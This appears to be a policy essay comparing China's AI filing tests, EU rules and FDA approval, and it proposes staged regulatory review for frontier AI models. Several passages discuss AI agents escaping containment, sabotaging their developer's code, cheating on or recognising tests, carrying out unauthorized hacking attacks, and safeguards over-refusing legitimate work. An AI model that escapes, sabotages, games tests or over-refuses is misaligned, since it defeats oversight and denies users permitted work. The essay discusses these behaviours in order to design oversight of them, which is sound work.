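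By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them in that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists 48 more for January and February in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and another 72 for March and April, for a total of 868. Companies that build an application on a filed model only have to register the application locally, and 530 had been registered by then. This spares officials from reviewing the same model repeatedly. But the announcements cover only the services that passed, so outsiders can't work out how many failed or why.

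### Two thousand questions

China's current test standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation, shows that Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted it. Providers write their own questions and run the tests, or hire someone to do so. The main text sets the 90 per cent pass mark for safe answers, and an appendix of reference methods describes how to measure it:

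| What the test measures | Size of the question bank | Random sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% are |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

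In China, the questions a model must answer include some about the country's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by refusing to discuss these subjects at all. The limit on wrong refusals is a good idea that Western developers could copy. Nobody had said in advance how much legitimate security work Anthropic's Fable 5 could block.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure the average fairly well. A service that gave unsafe answers 12 per cent of the time would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing. But the average can hide a complete failure on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on terrorism, or 2.5 per cent of the total, so a model that answered all of them badly and everything else well would score about 97.5 per cent. It could also pass the refusal test, where only 20 of the 500 questions need to be on the subject. The FDA looks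 at each serious reaction separately, because a drug that destroys a few patients' livers is unsafe even if many other patients feel fine.

The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Training and testing on the same questions would inflate the score, as a leak does. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem if the new questions really differ from the old ones.

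After an important update, the provider must carry out another in-house assessment. CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies change their models quickly.

### What the Chinese tests leave out

Of the 31 risks, 8 concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and pornography. Another 9 are kinds of discrimination, 5 are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and 7 are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last 2, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

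China's tests do not cover a model's ability to hack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. A question about explosives might fall under terrorism, but the tests assess what the model writes, not what it can do. A model could get a perfect score and still be able to break into another company's servers. Chinese officials know about such dangers, and a government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses both weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

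### How the two compare with drug approval

Neither system copies the FDA, but each has parts of its process:

| | US drugs | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Sponsor writes it; FDA sees it before human trials | Developer writes it; AI Office learns the details from the report | Provider writes the questions to a national standard |
| Standard for passing | Set in the protocol before the trial | Risk levels that the developer chooses | Percentages that apply to everyone |
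| Raw results | Data on individual patients | Five examples per test, more on request | Test questions and an assessment; officials can try the service |
| Permission before release | Required | Not required | Required in practice for public services |
| Powers afterwards | New studies, label changes, withdrawal | Access to the model, fines, withdrawal | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

China's common pass mark prevents a provider from lowering the standard after a bad result. An equivalent for the European list of dangers would be hard to write, because a 10 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for rude answers but not for help with a nerve agent. The EU avoids this problem by letting each developer choose its own levels, which the developer can later revise if it records the change and the reason.

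A regulator that requires permission before release still has to enforce its rules afterward. In July 2026, the Chinese regulator reported that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is about ten times the number of services and applications on the official lists at the end of April. Some of those products may not have needed to file, but much of the market appears never to do so.

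China's experience is also some evidence that compulsory review would not halt AI development. Its companies completed hundreds of filings in 2025, and DeepSeek and others still produced models that competed with American ones. But they could train models and use them internally without filing, and a few thousand questions take little time to run. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took more than a year, would be much harder to wait for.

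## What a staged evidence file for an AI model would have to contain

An evidence file for AI would have to start before training, because a model can do harm while its developer is still building and testing it. Someone outside the company would also need the power to refuse permission to proceed. Drug law has both features, but every existing arrangement for AI lacks at least one.

| | US drugs | AI developers' own stages | US voluntary review | European Union | China |
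|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test plan | Sponsor | Developer | Government | Developer | Provider, to a national standard |
| Who runs the tests | Sponsor | Developer and testers it invites | Government | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Provider, or a company it hires |
| Who sees the failures | FDA | Developer, sometimes its testers | Government | AI Office, through the model report | Provider; officials get its assessment |
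| Who can stop the next step | FDA | Developer | Developer | Developer; the Commission only after release | Internet regulator |
| How long review takes | 30 days for a first trial, about 10 months for most new drugs | As long as the developer likes | Up to 30 days | No review required before release | No fixed limit |
| What silence means | A first trial can start; a drug can't go on sale | No outsider has to answer | Developer can release | Developer can release | Service can't open |

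China is the only AI case where an outsider can keep a model from the public, and its tests leave out hacking and weapons. None of the cases requires a developer to get outside permission before starting a dangerous test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that American law require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would run the required tests.

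### Before training and internal use

In this hypothetical example, a company plans to train a model that it expects to beat all others at programming and biology, and then to host it for the public. A regulator has the legal power to refuse permission. The numbers are illustrative.

At least 30 days before training, the company files a development plan that covers the computing and data, the security of the weights, and every system the model's agents will be able to reach. The plan also lists the outsiders most at risk if an agent escapes, with a phone number for each. Following Salvador's design, it forecasts the model's scores at several points in training. A short safety case explains why the run can't do serious harm, and the people who reached that conclusion sign it.

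The endpoint at this stage is containment. Outside testers stage 59 escapes of different kinds, and the monitoring system has to catch them all. A system that missed 5 per cent of such escapes would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The drill can't cover escapes that the testers didn't think of, so the plan also needs a stopping rule. Training stops if an agent reaches a forbidden network, if supposedly isolated agents make contact, or if a score rises above its forecast range. It restarts only when the regulator agrees in writing. If the regulator hasn't answered the original plan after 30 days, the company can start training on isolated computers, but it needs explicit approval before giving the model live internet access. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, so the wait should cause little delay.

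Once the company has trained the model, an independent board like a drug trial's ethics board has a week to decide whether staff can use it. The regulator decides separately whether the model can help build its successors. Amodei would require a 60-to-90-day wait before the model does that work. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, to better protect the weights and make the model follow its developer's intentions more reliably.

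A waiting period does little good unless someone uses it to run tests the model could fail. The company's file should name those tests, such as a search for sabotage in code the model has written for its own developer, and state which results would extend the wait.

### Contained testing

The company can now test the model in the approved environment, and needs new permission only for riskier set-ups.

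Before each group of tests, the company registers a protocol that fixes the harness, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the main score. The protocol also specifies how testers will treat cheating, how much cheating will void the result, and what they will do with runs in which the model recognises a test. If the questions are secret, the company registers a hash of them.

The endpoints cover what the model can do with its safeguards off, what it does without being asked, and how well the safeguards resist attack. For example, the protocol could require the company to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model's true rate of unauthorized attacks in simulations is below 1 per cent. A company that ran 300 simulations would pass only if it had no failures, while one that ran 1,000 could have up to four, which gives companies a reason to run more tests. GPT-6 Astra would have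 failed, because it carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs with its hacking filters off.

Licensed outsiders repeat a random tenth of the tests, and the company stores complete logs where the model can't alter them. The stopping rule from training still applies. The company must report an escape within seven days, even if nobody was hurt.

### Limited release

The company next asks to give 200 organizations access. It submits the test results, a plan for analysing how the organizations use the model, and a brochure that lists the misbehaviour they should expect. The regulator has 30 days to answer. If the model has crossed a published danger threshold and the regulator doesn't answer in that time, the request is refused.

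The company then randomly picks which 100 organizations start first. After a month, it compares the two groups to see how much the model helped, for instance by counting the software flaws each group fixed. Anthropic could have done this when it added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June. Nobody would have waited long, and the results would have measured the benefit more reliably than a count of flaws found.

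The safety endpoint might be fewer than one serious unrequested action in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30,000 tasks without such an action, or 300 from each of the first 100 organizations. The company would need more tasks in practice, because those from the same organization tend to be similar. An independent committee, like the one that monitored the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial, would see every incident report and could halt the release immediately.

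### General release and afterwards

The application for general release contains the results of every registered test, including those the company abandoned. It also includes the figures from the limited release, an updated safety case, and a measurement of how much legitimate work the safeguards block. The company must demonstrate that it can switch the model off within hours.

One endpoint could be the time skilled attackers need to get forbidden help from the model. If a team succeeds in less than, say, 500 hours, the regulator refuses approval. It has 30 days to decide and can take another 30 if it gives written reasons. As with limited release, a model above the danger threshold can't proceed without the regulator's explicit approval. A company that wants to publish the weights applies separately and includes tests of the model after hostile fine-tuning.

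The law would also have to specify which companies must file. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These limits exempt small companies, but they could also exclude a cheap model with dangerous abilities. The regulator should therefore be able to add a developer based on its model's test results.

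After release, the company reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, as in Europe, and reruns the main tests each month with new questions. It pays for a trial with human participants about twice a year. Before release, the company and the regulator agree on the rate of serious incidents that will make the company return to the previous version. The regulator can suspend the model immediately but must hold a hearing within two weeks.

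Parts of this file already exist:

| Stage | What exists somewhere today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training and internal use | Notice of large runs (EU); internal safety reviews (OpenAI, Anthropic) | An outsider who has to agree; forecasts that bind the developer |
| Contained testing | Outside tests by agreement; a 30-minute stopping rule (OpenAI) | A compulsory register; numerical limits set beforehand |
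| Limited release | Access for selected partners (Anthropic, OpenAI) | A comparison group; misuse figures; an independent committee |
| General release | Model reports (EU); a common pass mark for unsafe answers (China) | A common standard for dangerous abilities; power to refuse a model that fails it |
| After release | Incident reports (EU, California); power to withdraw a model (EU) | Regular trials with people; agreed rates that trigger a return to an older version |

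Companies and governments have mostly built the parts that produce information, and the parts still missing are mainly those that would require someone to act on it.

### Benefit without a stated use

The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because the sponsor says what the drug is for. This is harder for medical products built on general-purpose models. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written for an advisory committee, the FDA warned that the limits of such a product's intended use can be hard to establish. Without those limits, the agency may not know which risk class the product belongs in.

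The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests evaluating "the final user-facing device", set up as people will use it, and not the underlying model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA accepts that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing. It is therefore considering an approach based on how the medical profession examines doctors without testing them on every case they might meet.

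The maker would first run benchmarks. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices cleared, lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and staying within the device's purpose. A device would do badly if it missed real emergencies or sent every patient to hospital.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might use past patients' records, actors playing patients, or "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside doctors without affecting anyone's care. The FDA would ask for more evidence if the device acted more independently or if a wrong answer could do more damage. It might not always require a new study on patients.

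Shadow deployment would work well for AI agents. An agent could propose actions for a month while people did the real work, and testers could count the proposals that would have caused harm. But testing only finished products for their intended uses would miss dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so somebody would still have to test the underlying model for those.

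A regulator could set different requirements for the two approvals that Stein and Dunlop proposed. For general release, it would only set limits on the gravest harms. For a risky use, such as deciding which hospital patients to treat first, the company would have to prove a benefit. A fairly useless model could then reach the public, but this matters less than it does with drugs, because a programmer can usually see whether code works, while a patient who recovers can't tell whether the pill helped.

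The FDA has suggested connecting the two judgements by letting a model's developer give the agency confidential information about the model, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the developer's file would not authorize any use of the model. Filing would also be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics. If a national AI regulator already held a compulsory file, it could share the relevant parts.

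The FDA has not adopted any of this as policy, and it has received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says the approach would almost certainly require new legislation. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA has not explained how makers should set their pass marks or settled how large the tests should be.

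The FDA also has little experience with generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) counted about 1,450 authorized AI devices, apparently none of which used generative AI. Innolitics, however, mentions one, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model talks to the patient but a fixed set of rules makes the decisions.

### Three thousand clean tests

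Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If 1.2 billion people used it each week and had one conversation each, the number of failures could be as high as:

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,200,000 a week

This is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, and the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, that failures are independent, that the graders catch every failure, and that the company doesn't change the model afterwards. Testers often ask harder questions than ordinary users do, which would make the limit too high. But users also do things no tester thought of, which could make it too low, and if graders missed half the failures, the correct limit would be twice as high.

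The company would need 3.6 million clean tests to bring the limit down to 1,000 failures a week. Software could run that many, but people could not read all the answers, so the company would have to rely on another model to grade most of them.

A gradual release can reveal some failures that the tests miss. If the company first opened the model to 1 per cent of its users, those users would have 12 million conversations in a week. A failure that occurred once in 1,000 conversations would happen about 12,000 times, and the company would probably notice it if the harm was visible in its records. It could then halt the release before the other 99 per cent had access.

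The average failure rate is less useful for judging deliberate misuse, because somebody who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A program could make that many attempts in an afternoon unless the company noticed and closed the account. The imagined application therefore gives the number of hours attackers need to get a forbidden answer, which is more informative than the share of requests the model refuses.

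Since the acceptable rate also depends on the harm, the protocol needs a separate limit for each serious danger.

### Reviews that outlast the lead

OpenAI replaced its best model within about three months this summer. If two companies kept up that pace and alternated in releasing the best model, each model would lead for about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of that time, and a 60-day review would take longer than those seven weeks.

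If the same review delayed every developer's models by a month, though, the gaps between releases would stay the same. Users would get each improvement later, but no company would fall behind because of the review unless a competitor avoided it, as a foreign one might.

The imagined company would spend at least 90 days between the end of testing and general release, with 30 days each for the first review, the limited release and the final review. By comparison, OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after it first warned about the model's hacking ability. The regulator could cut the 90 days to about 60 by examining the limited-release data as they arrived, much as the FDA lets sponsors of some urgent drugs submit an application in parts.

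Sixty days is still a serious delay, and it makes sense only for models that might be very dangerous. A model that stays well below every danger threshold could go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objected. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model by at least six weeks suggests that a leading company can survive a delay of roughly this length, at least once.

### Planned changes

A company may change a hosted model every few weeks, and no regulator could repeat the whole review each time. The FDA addresses this problem for AI medical devices with a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes in its original application the changes it expects to make later. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, lists the plan's three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

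Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review. The maker may have to apply again if a new version misses the plan's performance standard or if it wants to do something the plan doesn't cover. The FDA also guards against gradual drift when a maker seeks clearance because its device resembles an earlier one. The maker must compare its device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the earlier device's plan.

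For the imagined model, a plan might let the company retrain a filter that blocks too much legitimate work. The company would rerun its registered tests with new questions, and no danger score could exceed the last fully reviewed version's by more than a fixed amount. The company would have to file again before giving the model new tools, letting it work unsupervised for longer or weakening a safeguard. The limits should depend on what the model does, because fine-tuning on ten examples can undo its safeguards with very little computing.

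Such plans work best when a company can predict what a change will do. A program that detects strokes on brain scans will still detect strokes after it is retrained. But extra training that makes a general-purpose model better at programming may also make it better at hacking. Large amounts of new training should therefore trigger a full set of tests, whatever the company expects.

A developer may also update a model without asking the device makers whose products depend on it. The FDA has asked for advice on how device makers should detect and assess such updates, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An AI regulator could make this easier by requiring developers to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for a fixed period.

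A regulator can try such plans before it has written general rules for them. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first ones as early as 2020. Congress didn't expressly authorize them until 2022. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would go further by letting the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

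### Evidence promised for later

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. AI developers would probably welcome the same arrangement. Lenz says the FDA's device centre has suggested such arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

The record of existing AI devices supports that reluctance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. For 28 of these, the main endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate, and for just three it was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most AI devices reach the market because they resemble an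 earlier device, and this route usually requires no new trial on patients.

The true number of trials is probably higher. Makers may have done studies they never published, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, which may not include trials that began after clearance. They also didn't compare AI devices with other devices, many of which lack such trials too. If a program only measures the size of a heart chamber, a doctor may only need to know how accurate it is.

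A separate study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found little strong evidence for the 691 devices it covers, which were cleared by 2023. Study details were available for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomized trials. Even if both counts missed many trials, it seems that when the law lets makers sell devices without testing whether patients do better, they seldom run that test.

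Problems emerge after sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which about 6 per cent were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. They propose staged trials, the last of which would enrol at least 2,000 patients after the device is on the market. By then the maker would already have customers, so it might neglect that trial, as drug sponsors neglected many of the studies they had promised.

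An AI regulator could prevent this by making permission temporary. Permission for general release might lapse after six months unless the company had filed its monitoring data and the results of its latest trial with human participants. The company would have to act to keep its model on sale, so the regulator could avoid a fight like the FDA's years-long effort to remove Makena. Expiry would not affect weights that people had already downloaded, so a developer should have to finish those studies before publishing a model's weights.
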